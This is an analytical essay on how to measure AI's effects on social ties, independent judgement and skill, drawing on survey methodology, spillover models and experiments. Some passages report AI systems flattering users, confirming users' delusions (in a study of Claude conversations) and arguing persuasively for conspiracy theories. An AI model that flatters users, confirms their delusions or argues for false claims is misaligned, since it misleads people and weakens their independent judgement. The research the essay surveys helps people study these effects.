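Even a good survey can show a sharp decline in social ties that didn't happen. *Social isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) compared the GSS name generator's results from 1985 and 2004. The average number of confidants people named fell from 2.94 to 2.08, and the share who named nobody rose from about 10% to about 25%. Newspapers reported that Americans had become lonelier, although the survey measured confidants, not loneliness.

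Claude Fischer (2009), in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks*, argued that the increase in isolation was almost certainly a data error. He based this partly on which people had supposedly become isolated.

| Share who named nobody | 1985 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 8.9% | 25.0% |
| Married people | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| People with postgraduate degrees | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| People the interviewer rated friendly and interested | 6.0% | 23.7% |

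No obvious social change would leave one in five married people with nobody to talk to, not even their spouse. Answers to other questions in the same survey also contradicted the result. In 2002, only 5% of respondents had no friend or relative close enough to discuss important problems with, even though the question excluded colleagues and family at home. In 2004, 80% of the people who named no confidant said they kept in contact with at least three friends or relatives.

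The survey's staff searched their records and found 41 people they had wrongly coded as naming nobody, far too few to explain the rise. Fischer showed that a larger error of this kind could explain it. If 20% of the people in the 1985 survey had been randomly recorded as naming nobody, the share recorded that way would have risen from 8.9% to 27.1%, close to the 2004 figure.

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and Marginals*, accepted that the 2004 data contained too many isolated people, as they had already suspected in 2006. They estimated that about 208 people in 2004 and 42 in 1985 were wrongly recorded as naming nobody. Without them, isolation rose from 6% to 10%. They still found that the average number of confidants fell by about one, and they had a good argument against purely random error. If some answers had turned into "nobody" at random, the people who named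 someone should have named as many confidants as before. By Fischer's own figures, their average fell from about 3.3 to 2.7.

Tiredness could explain some of that fall too. In 2004, the question came near the end of the interview, right after a long series about the organisations people belonged to. Members had to give the name, address and telephone number of one organisation. Some respondents may have learned that every answer led to more questions, and so named fewer confidants than they had.

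Interviewers had a similar reason to cut interviews short, because recording "nobody" let them skip all the follow-up questions. According to Marsden and colleagues, Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin (2013) found that the people who named nobody in 2004 were concentrated among particular interviewers. Real isolation might vary between the areas where interviewers worked, but probably not that sharply. Paik and Sanchagrin's abstract, which Lewis (2013) reprints in *Buddy system*, also reports that networks looked smaller in surveys where interviewers affected the answers more.

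An experiment in the 2010 GSS tested how the question's position affected answers. About 5% of people named nobody when it came midway through the interview, as in 1985, compared with more than 20% when it came near the end, as in 2004. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because the two groups answered in the same year and differed mainly in the questionnaire they got. An internet survey that year, which had no interviewer to rush respondents, gave results close to those of the midway version.

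Lee and Bearman offer another explanation in *Important Matters in Political Context* (2017). The 2004 survey took place during a bitterly fought election, which may have led people to interpret "important matters" as politics and leave out anyone with whom they discussed only other subjects.

On balance, the near-tripling of isolation was an artefact, but the average number of confidants may have fallen a little. It was about 2.9 in 1985 and 2.5 in the midway version in 2010. *Transformation of social relationships in COVID-19 America* reports that it was still below the 1985 level in 2022, though people may also have changed their minds about what counts as important.

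A similar puzzle has appeared in Taiwan, where the share of people with nobody to turn to or confide in rose from 6% in 1997 to 29% in 2017. *Social Isolation by Design* (2026) found that people who were keen to make a good impression named fewer confidants, perhaps because they thought it improper to discuss friends with a stranger. That would explain the rise only if Taiwanese people had become much keener to make a good impression over those 20 years.

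These errors could easily recur in studies of AI. Suppose a survey finds that people have, on average, half a confidant fewer in 2030 than in 2022. Researchers should check whether the question has moved within the questionnaire, whether the interviewers have changed and whether respondents still take "someone you talk to" to mean a person before they blame chatbots. If they have to change the survey's method, they can give the old and new versions to random halves of the sample in the same year, as the GSS did in 2010.

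### Trends that began before chatbots

Time-diary data are less alarming than the confidant data. In *Social Isolation in America?*, Roth (2024) used the American Time Use Survey to estimate, over a 20-year period, how many people had no social contact on a given day. Roth found no clear rise in the 2000s or 2010s, but a marked one during the pandemic. The GSS has also measured, since 1974, how often people spend a social evening with others. According to the studies that Marsden and colleagues review, evenings with neighbours have become less common, while those with friends and relatives have held steady or become slightly more frequent.

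A survey that asks each person about a single day can't show whether the same people are alone every day. If 10% of people are alone on an average day, they could be the same 10% every day, or everyone could be spending one day in ten alone, and only the first case would be alarming.

The decline in evenings with neighbours began decades before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. AI could have sped up a decline or slowed a recovery since 2022, but the national trend can't show whether it did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people had no contact on an average day in 2019, 16% in 2021 and 13% in 2026. Isolation would be up since 2019 but down since 2021, so whether AI looks harmful or helpful would depend on the starting year. Measuring AI's effect requires an estimate of what the 2026 figure would have been if nobody had used chatbots. If isolation would have fallen to 11% as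 social life recovered from the pandemic, chatbots may have added 2 points. If it would have stayed at 14%, they may have removed 1. Even then, the difference would include the effects of any other changes the estimate left out, such as working from home.

### How one person's use reduces another's contact

Comparing users with non-users at the same moment avoids the problem of national trends, since both groups lived through the pandemic. But this comparison has another flaw, because non-users may also have lost contact with friends who use AI.

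A simple model shows how large this spillover could be. Suppose that 30% of people use AI, and that each user drops a tenth of their contacts at random. People mix at random, so 30% of everyone's contacts are users. A contact survives only if neither person drops it. Between two users, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Between a user and a non-user it is 0.9, and two non-users always stay in touch. The share of contacts that each group keeps is then

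$$\text{users: } 0.3 \times 0.81 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.873$$

$$\text{non-users: } 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.97$$

Users lose 12.7% of their contacts and non-users lose 3%. A trial comparing them would find a difference of 9.7 percentage points and miss the 3% that both groups lost because of other people's use. The error is proportionally larger for society as a whole. Multiplying the 9.7-point difference by the 30% of people who use AI gives an average loss of 2.9%, about half the true average of 5.9%.

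More generally, if a share $p$ of people use AI and each user drops a share $d$ of their contacts, non-users lose a share $pd$ of theirs, and the difference between the two groups' losses is $d(1 - pd)$. The table shows how these figures change as AI spreads, with $d$ still at a tenth.

| Share using AI | Users lose | Non-users lose | Difference | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.7% | 3.0% | 9.7 points | 5.9% |
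| 60% | 15.4% | 6.0% | 9.4 points | 11.6% |
| 90% | 18.1% | 9.0% | 9.1 points | 17.2% |

The total loss almost triples between the first row and the last, but the difference between users and non-users gets slightly smaller. A series of trials over those years would suggest that the harm was stable or even fading. The trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks also can't detect losses that users and non-users share.

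Real friendships don't follow these rules exactly. If users knew only other users, they would lose 19% of their contacts and non-users would lose none, so comparing the two groups would show the whole loss. A non-user whose friend withdraws might call someone else, which would reduce the loss, or download a chatbot, which would increase it. If AI saved users time and they spent it with friends, non-users would gain company too, and a trial would underestimate the benefit.

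Users may also affect others through their behaviour. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (2026) that habits people form with chatbots spread to their dealings with one another. For example, someone used to a chatbot's instant and sympathetic replies might become impatient with a friend who takes two days to answer. This is plausible but has not been demonstrated, and a count of contacts would not detect it unless the friend stopped keeping in touch.

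### Randomising whole schools and towns

Researchers can recover the missing part of the effect by randomly assigning whole groups instead of individuals. If they gave a companion chatbot to everyone in some randomly chosen towns and to nobody in others, most of a person's contacts would have the chatbot if that person did, and lack it if that person didn't. The difference in outcomes between the two groups of towns would then include most of the spillovers.

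A better version also varies the share of people who get the chatbot. Suppose researchers randomly divide university halls of residence into three sets and give the chatbot to none, 30% or 60% of the students in each, chosen at random. If the model above is right, students without the chatbot will lose none of their contacts in the first set, 3% in the second and 6% in the third. Because none of these students has the chatbot, the differences between sets measure the spillover directly. Comparing students who have it with those in halls where nobody does gives the full effect on users.

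The researchers could also ask every student in a hall to name their friends. Both students in a friendship would then report on it, so the researchers could check whether it had really lapsed when one of them stopped mentioning the other.

The main cost is size. People in the same hall resemble each other and share the same events, so 100 students in one hall provide less information than 100 students in 100 halls. If each group has $m$ members and a share $\rho$ of the variation in the outcome lies between groups, the number of people needed becomes

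$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}\,\big[1 + (m - 1)\rho\big],$$

where $d$ is now the size of the effect in SD. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes 1,600 people per condition if researchers assign them individually. With halls of 100 students and 5% of the variation between halls, it takes about 9,500, or 95 halls per condition.

Students' contacts outside their hall also dilute the spillover. If half of a student's contacts live elsewhere and don't have the companion, the spillover in the 30% halls falls from 3% to 1.5%. Dilution would be smaller in whole towns, but few researchers could afford to study 95 of them. People in every town can already get a chatbot, so the study would compare towns with more AI use to towns with less.

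For general assistants, the most practical group to study is probably the office, since the accountant's colleagues may bring her their questions again only if they stop using ChatGPT too. A trial could have all the staff in some offices give up AI for a month, and only a third of the staff in others.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

Spillovers can also trap people into using something they wish did not exist. In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They asked each student to put a price on three ways of spending four weeks without the app.

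| Arrangement | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student quits after others at the college are paid to quit | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These amounts are averages. Of the TikTok users, 60% would have paid for everyone to quit together, as would 46% of the Instagram users. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid more, $65 on average, for the others to quit. Including them raises the TikTok average from $24 to $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

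The usual way to value a free app is to ask what people would need to be paid to give it up, which suggests that TikTok was worth $55 a month to its users. But part of that is the cost of being left out while everyone else stays:

$$\underbrace{55}_{\text{payment to quit alone}} = \underbrace{-24}_{\text{value of TikTok existing}} + \underbrace{79}_{\text{cost of being left out}}$$

The middle row of the table shows why students can't easily escape by agreeing to quit. Even if many others had left, the average student would still have wanted to be paid $39 to leave, so each would be tempted to stay.

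To check whether the students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones, the team asked the same questions about map apps. Students still placed a large positive value on those when everyone would lose them. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part, so the averages may not apply to students in general. The mass deactivation also never took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a college. The Instagram users had put the chance of that at about 45%, so most of them probably took the question seriously, but the study could not test whether they would have liked the result.

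The experiment didn't cover AI, and a general assistant may be more like a map than like TikTok. The accountant probably uses ChatGPT because it answers her questions, whether or not the people she works with use it. But if her colleagues no longer have time for questions because everyone is expected to ask ChatGPT first, she will lose more by giving it up alone than by giving it up along with them. Making the same three offers to a whole office would measure the difference. Until someone does this, the fact that a billion people choose to use AI is weak evidence that they are better off than they would be if nobody used it.

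### People with many ties and people with few

An average can hide opposite effects. Suppose half the population has five confidants each and gains an average of half a confidant through AI, while the other half has one each and loses an average of half. The overall average stays at three, although the people with the fewest confidants now have even fewer.

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) that AI companions will have roughly this effect. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes their reasoning. People with strong families and friendships can use a companion to rehearse a difficult conversation or to cope with stress until a friend is free. Isolated people are more likely to use it in place of company, and may gradually lose social skills for lack of practice. Their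 article proposes a framework based on earlier studies and doesn't include a new trial.

There is decent evidence for one step of the argument, that isolated people rely more on AI companions. Among the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, those with smaller social networks were more likely to say they used it mainly for companionship. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 90% of 1,006 students who used Replika reported loneliness. But these findings are as consistent with people using companions to make up for a lack of human contact as with companions replacing that contact.

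By contrast, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that older people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over, 168 of whom used AI for company. The difference in loneliness was largest among people with few human ties. On a three-question loneliness scale, which usually runs from 3 to 9, it was 1.6 points at the lower quartile of social connection and 0.7 points at the upper quartile.

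The gaps in loneliness between AI users and non-users are very large compared with the effects that randomised trials have found over several weeks, which suggests that much of the difference existed before anyone used AI. An isolated 75-year-old who learns to talk to a chatbot may be healthier or more outgoing than one who doesn't, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for health and digital circumstances. Well-connected people also tend to score near the bottom of the loneliness scale, which leaves less room for users and non-users to differ. That alone could make the gap look larger among isolated people, so the larger gap doesn't show that AI companions help isolated older people most.

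The survey also found that users who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier, though it can't show which came first.

Even if the Guangzhou result is right, it doesn't refute the argument about inequality, because people can feel less lonely while losing ties.

A randomised trial could measure both loneliness and social ties, and compare the effects on people with few ties and people with many. If half the participants have few ties, detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the effects on the two groups requires about 6,400 people in each condition, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of 0.1 SD.

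Other people's AI use could also hit isolated people hardest. In the model where 30% of people use AI, a non-user has a 3% chance of losing any given contact. A non-user with one confidant therefore has a 3% chance of ending up with none, while the chance of losing all three confidants is about 1 in 37,000. Surveys should report how many people have no confidants as well as the average number, although the GSS dispute shows that tired respondents and hurried interviewers can badly distort the count of people with none.

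## Whether people keep forming their own beliefs

Counting friends and confidants doesn't show whether people still make up their own minds. An accountant could keep all her friends and still accept whatever ChatGPT tells her about tax law.

Making up one's own mind, or epistemic independence, is different from accuracy. Suppose the accountant gets 85% of tax questions right on her own and ChatGPT gets 95% right. If she accepts all its answers, she will be right more often than she was alone, but she will catch none of its mistakes. Suppose instead that she checks each answer, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrules 1% of the right ones. The table shows how often she would be right, both now and if a change in the law made ChatGPT much less reliable.

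| How she works | ChatGPT is right 95% of the time | ChatGPT is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 85% | 85% |
| Accepts every answer | 95% | 60% |
| Checks every answer | 97% | 83% |

As long as ChatGPT is reliable, people who check its answers score almost the same on accuracy tests as people who accept them unchecked. The gap becomes large only when ChatGPT starts to make mistakes, so researchers need to measure independence separately from accuracy.

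### Five ways to measure independence

Psychologists often measure how far people move towards advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If an accountant first estimates a client's tax bill at £40,000, ChatGPT's estimate is £60,000 and she settles on £55,000, she has moved £15,000 of the £20,000 towards ChatGPT's figure, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

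A high weight isn't necessarily a fault. If her errors and ChatGPT's are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate final estimate gives the advice a weight of

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{AI}}^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of each one's errors. If hers is £10,000 and ChatGPT's is £5,000, the best weight is 0.8, so 0.75 is close to ideal. It would be worrying if she gave the same weight to ChatGPT on questions it usually gets wrong.

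*Rejection of wrong advice* tests whether people still form their own beliefs. Researchers plant errors in some of the AI's advice, then subtract the share of right advice a person rejects from the share of wrong advice they reject. An accountant who checks everything, and rejects 60% of the wrong advice and 1% of the right advice, scores 59 points. People who accept all the advice or reject all of it score zero. This is probably the best single measure, because people score well only if they can tell wrong advice from right, and stubbornness alone doesn't raise their score.

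*Variety of sources* is easier to track over years. If a share $p_j$ of someone's questions goes to source $j$, the effective number of sources is $1/\sum p_j^2$. An accountant who takes 80% of her questions to ChatGPT, 10% to a colleague and 10% to the tax office has about 1.5 sources, compared with 3 if she divided them equally. The figure will be too high if the colleague also gets his answers from ChatGPT.

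*Persistence* is whether a changed belief lasts, measured by asking about it again weeks or months later. A belief may last because the person understood the reasons for it or because she never thought about it again, so it helps to ask for her reasons too.

*Similarity across users* is measured by the spread of answers within a group. If AI makes people think alike, the spread should shrink, but one person's answers alone would not show this.

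### Television and the "mean world"

The communication scholar George Gerbner made the best-known claim that a medium can slowly change what people believe. His team counted the violence in American television programmes and then asked viewers about real life, for example whether the chance of being involved in violence in a given week was nearer 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Heavy viewers were more likely to choose 1 in 10, the "television answer". In *Living with Television* (1976), Gerbner and Larry Gross argued that years of viewing "cultivate" television's picture of the world, which is more dangerous and less trustworthy than the real one.

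The correlations are small. In 1997, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan, who worked in Gerbner's tradition, averaged the results from two decades of studies and got about 0.09. In 2021, they and Erik Hermann averaged five decades of results and got about 0.11. At a correlation of 0.1, about 53% of people who watch more television than the median would be more fearful than the median, compared with 47% of people who watch less.

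Researchers also dispute whether television causes even this much. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald (1979) surveyed people in Toronto and found that the overall link between viewing and fear disappeared once they adjusted for crime in the neighbourhood. People in dangerous areas watched more television and had good reason to be afraid. Paul Hirsch (1980) reanalysed the General Social Survey data that Gerbner's team had used. When he adjusted for several background factors at once, most of the links vanished, and people who never watched television were more fearful than people who watched a little.

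Gerbner's team had two replies. The first was that television pulls different groups towards the same view, an effect they called mainstreaming. If it makes fearless people more afraid and frightened people less afraid, the overall correlation can be near zero even though television has affected both. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The second was that light viewers live among heavy viewers and watch plenty of television themselves, so comparing the two groups understates television's effect.

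Cultivation surveys alone are therefore weak evidence that television changed people's beliefs. Berlusconi's channels reached different parts of Italy at different times, and their arrival affected voting for over a decade. This is much better evidence that television can change beliefs.

### Learning a machine's bias

Experiments can show how people adopt an AI system's errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time, because exaggerating a slight tendency helped it predict noisy answers.

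New participants then gave their own answer to each group of faces, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. Their initial answers drifted towards the program's bias, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the program's showed no such drift. The program had therefore changed how people judged each group of faces even before they saw its answer. Counting how often people accepted its advice would not measure this effect.

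Part of the difference came from what participants believed about the source. Glickman and Sharot sometimes told participants that the program's answers came from a person, or that a person's answers came from AI. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when it differed from the one they were shown.

| Real source of the answers | Participants thought it was AI | Participants thought it was a person |
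|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| People | 32% | 11% |

In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right and decided how much weight to give an algorithm, both before seeing its answer. Learning from an algorithm that guessed 25 points too high on average pushed their own estimates up by about 2 points. In a longer follow-up with only that algorithm, participants' estimates ended up about 5 points too high on average. But learning from an accurate algorithm improved participants' own judgement, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

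Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. A survey that asks people how much AI has shaped their views will probably understate its influence when it has misled them.

These were quick perceptual judgements given without reasons, so participants could rely on little except the source's reputation. The results may not apply to someone who reads ChatGPT's argument and can look up the facts. Glickman and Sharot tested a somewhat more everyday situation using Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. People who saw its pictures became more likely to choose a white man when picking the probable financial manager from six photographs, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

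### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

Lasting influence can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The researchers gave both to GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to argue the person out of the belief, while a control group talked to it about something else. Arguing with the model for about eight minutes reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and belief had not significantly recovered ten days or two months later. These participants also became slightly less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories.

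*Science*, which published the trial, later issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which said that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had left stray rows in the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses in that data cover 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20% and still present after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

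People whose belief in conspiracy theories weakened after talking to an AI seem to have been persuaded mostly by its arguments, and revising a belief in the light of evidence is part of thinking for oneself. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI was human. A study of medical conspiracy theories, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing that they are AI. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, by contrast, the AI label roughly doubled or tripled how often people gave way. Perhaps people rely on a source's reputation when it gives an answer without reasons, and on the reasons when it gives them.

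But people don't reliably tell good reasons from bad ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had AI models argue for it or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and those arguing against the conspiracy were not consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the models that argued for the conspiracy as more informative, and came away trusting AI more.

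Arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the harm, which suggests that people used some judgement. Still, the model's behaviour protected them best. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. If people's beliefs improve only because their AI is honest, they are relying on the AI's judgement, like the accountant who accepts every answer.

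*Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes more recent work from the same line of research, which found that chatbots can also counter conspiracy theories that are just emerging. That would be useful, but users are least able to check a chatbot's claims for themselves when a theory is new.

### Acting on advice weeks later

People say they follow AI's advice on personal matters too. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which 2,302 adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. When asked two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

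In the control group, however, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although it had no instructions to give any. The 16-point difference between the groups is therefore a better measure of deference than the 75.6% figure alone. Giving the model access to personal details raised the share who said they had followed advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People were about as likely to follow advice that was hard to reverse or took a lot of time as they were to follow other advice, and more than 60% reported following even the high-stakes advice. This may be because the advice was good rather than because people lacked caution. The researchers judged that only 0.09% of the model's messages might be harmful and blocked those before anyone saw them, so the trial can't show whether people would have rejected bad advice.

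Other evidence suggests that people sometimes keep forming their own beliefs when they use AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People can trust an adviser without following its advice, so researchers can't use ratings of trust to measure independence.

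In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions over three weeks, or to a group with no AI. They chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering AI made no difference (0.01 SD) to intellectual humility, the willingness to admit that one might be wrong, and did not make people more certain of their views.

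The flattering AI changed where people wanted to go for advice. On a seven-point scale, their preference for asking friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as willing to ask the flattering AI as the people closest to them. This seemed to be because it made them feel understood rather than more certain. In a separate experiment, people who had just discussed a problem with a flattering AI were more likely to feel that they had talked it through enough (0.26 SD).

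Flattery from an AI could make people less independent by discouraging them from seeking a second opinion, even if it doesn't change their general humility. It also makes them less willing to repair a conflict. However, Ibrahim and colleagues measured what people felt inclined to do, and found no reduction in the time they spent with others. A longer study should record whom people actually consult before making a decision. People may also seek out flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

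### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments show how AI can affect people's judgement, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

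| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The researchers used AI models to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read them. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In the worst cases of reality distortion, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. Claude rarely made things up outright. More often, a user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it.

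Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Severe reality distortion is so rare that if the model wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the apparent cases would be false alarms. The small model also missed about 10% of the moderate and severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

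The team also looked for signs of actual harm, as well as the potential for it. They found signs that a user had come to believe something distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since most people who regret a message wouldn't go back and tell Claude.

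Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by its outcomes: false beliefs, judgements that aren't really the user's own, and actions that conflict with the user's values. Their study therefore doesn't measure epistemic independence itself, and losing a skill counts only if it leads to one of these outcomes. A study like this would not count an accountant who has stopped checking ChatGPT's answers, as long as those answers are correct.

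The main limitation for long-run questions is that the team couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Suppose everyone has two conversations a day, and 1 in 1,300 conversations has severe reality distortion potential. If these conversations are spread randomly across users, about 43% of users will have at least one in a year, most of them only one. If they are confined to one user in a hundred, each of those users will have about one a week. The first pattern might do little lasting harm and the second could be serious, but both would produce the same overall rate.

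The team examined change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply from around June 2025. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

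It is still unclear whether users became more dependent. They may instead have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also raise the share of rated conversations with this potential by reducing complaints. For example, if 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 500 are complaints about simple failures, halving the complaints raises the share from 2% to 2.7% without anyone's behaviour changing.

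Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted in a way they regretted. A company that trained its models on such ratings alone could therefore reward distortion. The team also tested a model that Anthropic trained to predict which replies people prefer. It neither favoured nor discouraged the risky replies much, so it didn't make the problem substantially worse.

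### Whether users come to think alike

Gerbner's idea of mainstreaming applies to AI, since a billion people now ask a few models their questions. If a model gives everyone the same answer and everyone gives that answer a weight of $w$, the spread of their beliefs is multiplied by $1 - w$. With a weight of 0.25, a spread of 20 points on a 100-point scale falls to 15.

But if a flattering model agrees with whatever each user already thinks, users' beliefs won't converge and may move apart. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made people's political views more extreme. Flattery can therefore widen the spread of beliefs, while giving everyone the same answer can narrow it. If a study finds no change in the spread, the two effects may have cancelled out.

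There is little direct evidence on whether AI use makes people's beliefs converge. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared the effects of talking to AI models with those of deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue using balanced information. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views, and the changes resembled those in the polls. The effects did not differ significantly between models, although participants' opinions of the conversations did. Switching to a competitor's model may therefore add less variety than users expect. These similarities are reassuring if the models were all balanced, but less so if the models and the polls share a bias.

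Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that short stories by people who could get ideas from GPT-4 were more similar to one another than stories by people without such help. This makes it plausible that AI also narrows the range of opinions people consider, but the experiment studied writing, and people can borrow a plot without changing their beliefs.

Convergence can be harmful even if it makes each person more accurate, because a group benefits when its members make different mistakes. Suppose 100 people estimate the cost of a bridge, each with a typical error of $\sigma$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error of their average is

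$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{100}}.$$

If 100 people each make an estimate with an error of £10 million and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is off by only £1 million. If they all consult the same AI, and it halves each person's error to £5 million but gives the errors a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by about £2.8 million. That is almost three times as much as before, even though each person is twice as accurate.

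A trial could test for convergence by comparing the spread of beliefs in a group that uses AI with the spread in a group that doesn't. With $n$ people in each group, the ratio of the two spreads has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting a 10% narrowing would take roughly 700 people per group. The trial should include questions with known answers, to show whether people are converging on the truth or on a shared mistake. It should also run long enough for the models to build up memories of their users, because people who at first converge on one model's answers might diverge again as it adapts to each of them.

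## What people can still do without the assistant

An accountant can only catch ChatGPT's mistakes if she knows enough tax law herself. To find out whether she is losing that knowledge by using ChatGPT, researchers have to test her without it.

### High scores in practice, low scores later

In the basic design, researchers measure everyone's skill and randomly choose who will practise with AI. They then test everyone without AI, straight after practice and again after a delay. These invented figures are for 200 trainee accountants solving tax problems.

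| | Before | During practice | Without AI, same day | Without AI, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with AI | 50% | 90% | 58% | 54% |
| Practised alone | 50% | 65% | 70% | 64% |

The trainees who used AI scored 25 points higher during practice than those who did not, but 12 points lower when tested without it and 10 points lower a month later. A firm that recorded only the practice work would conclude that AI had put its trainees ahead. The AI group's score did rise from 50% to 58%, but they would have learned more without AI. A researcher who tested only that group might think AI had helped them learn.

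If all the trainees then use AI at work, productivity figures will hide most of the gap. Suppose ChatGPT gets a share $a$ of problems right, and a trainee catches each of its mistakes with a probability equal to her unassisted score $s$. The share of problems she gets right with its help is

$$a + (1-a)\,s.$$

If ChatGPT gets 90% right ($a = 0.9$), trainees who practised alone get 97% right with its help and the others get 95.8%, so a 12-point gap in skill becomes a 1.2-point gap in output. If ChatGPT improves to 99%, the gap in output shrinks to 0.12 points. As AI improves, employers can therefore learn less about people's skills from the work they do with it.

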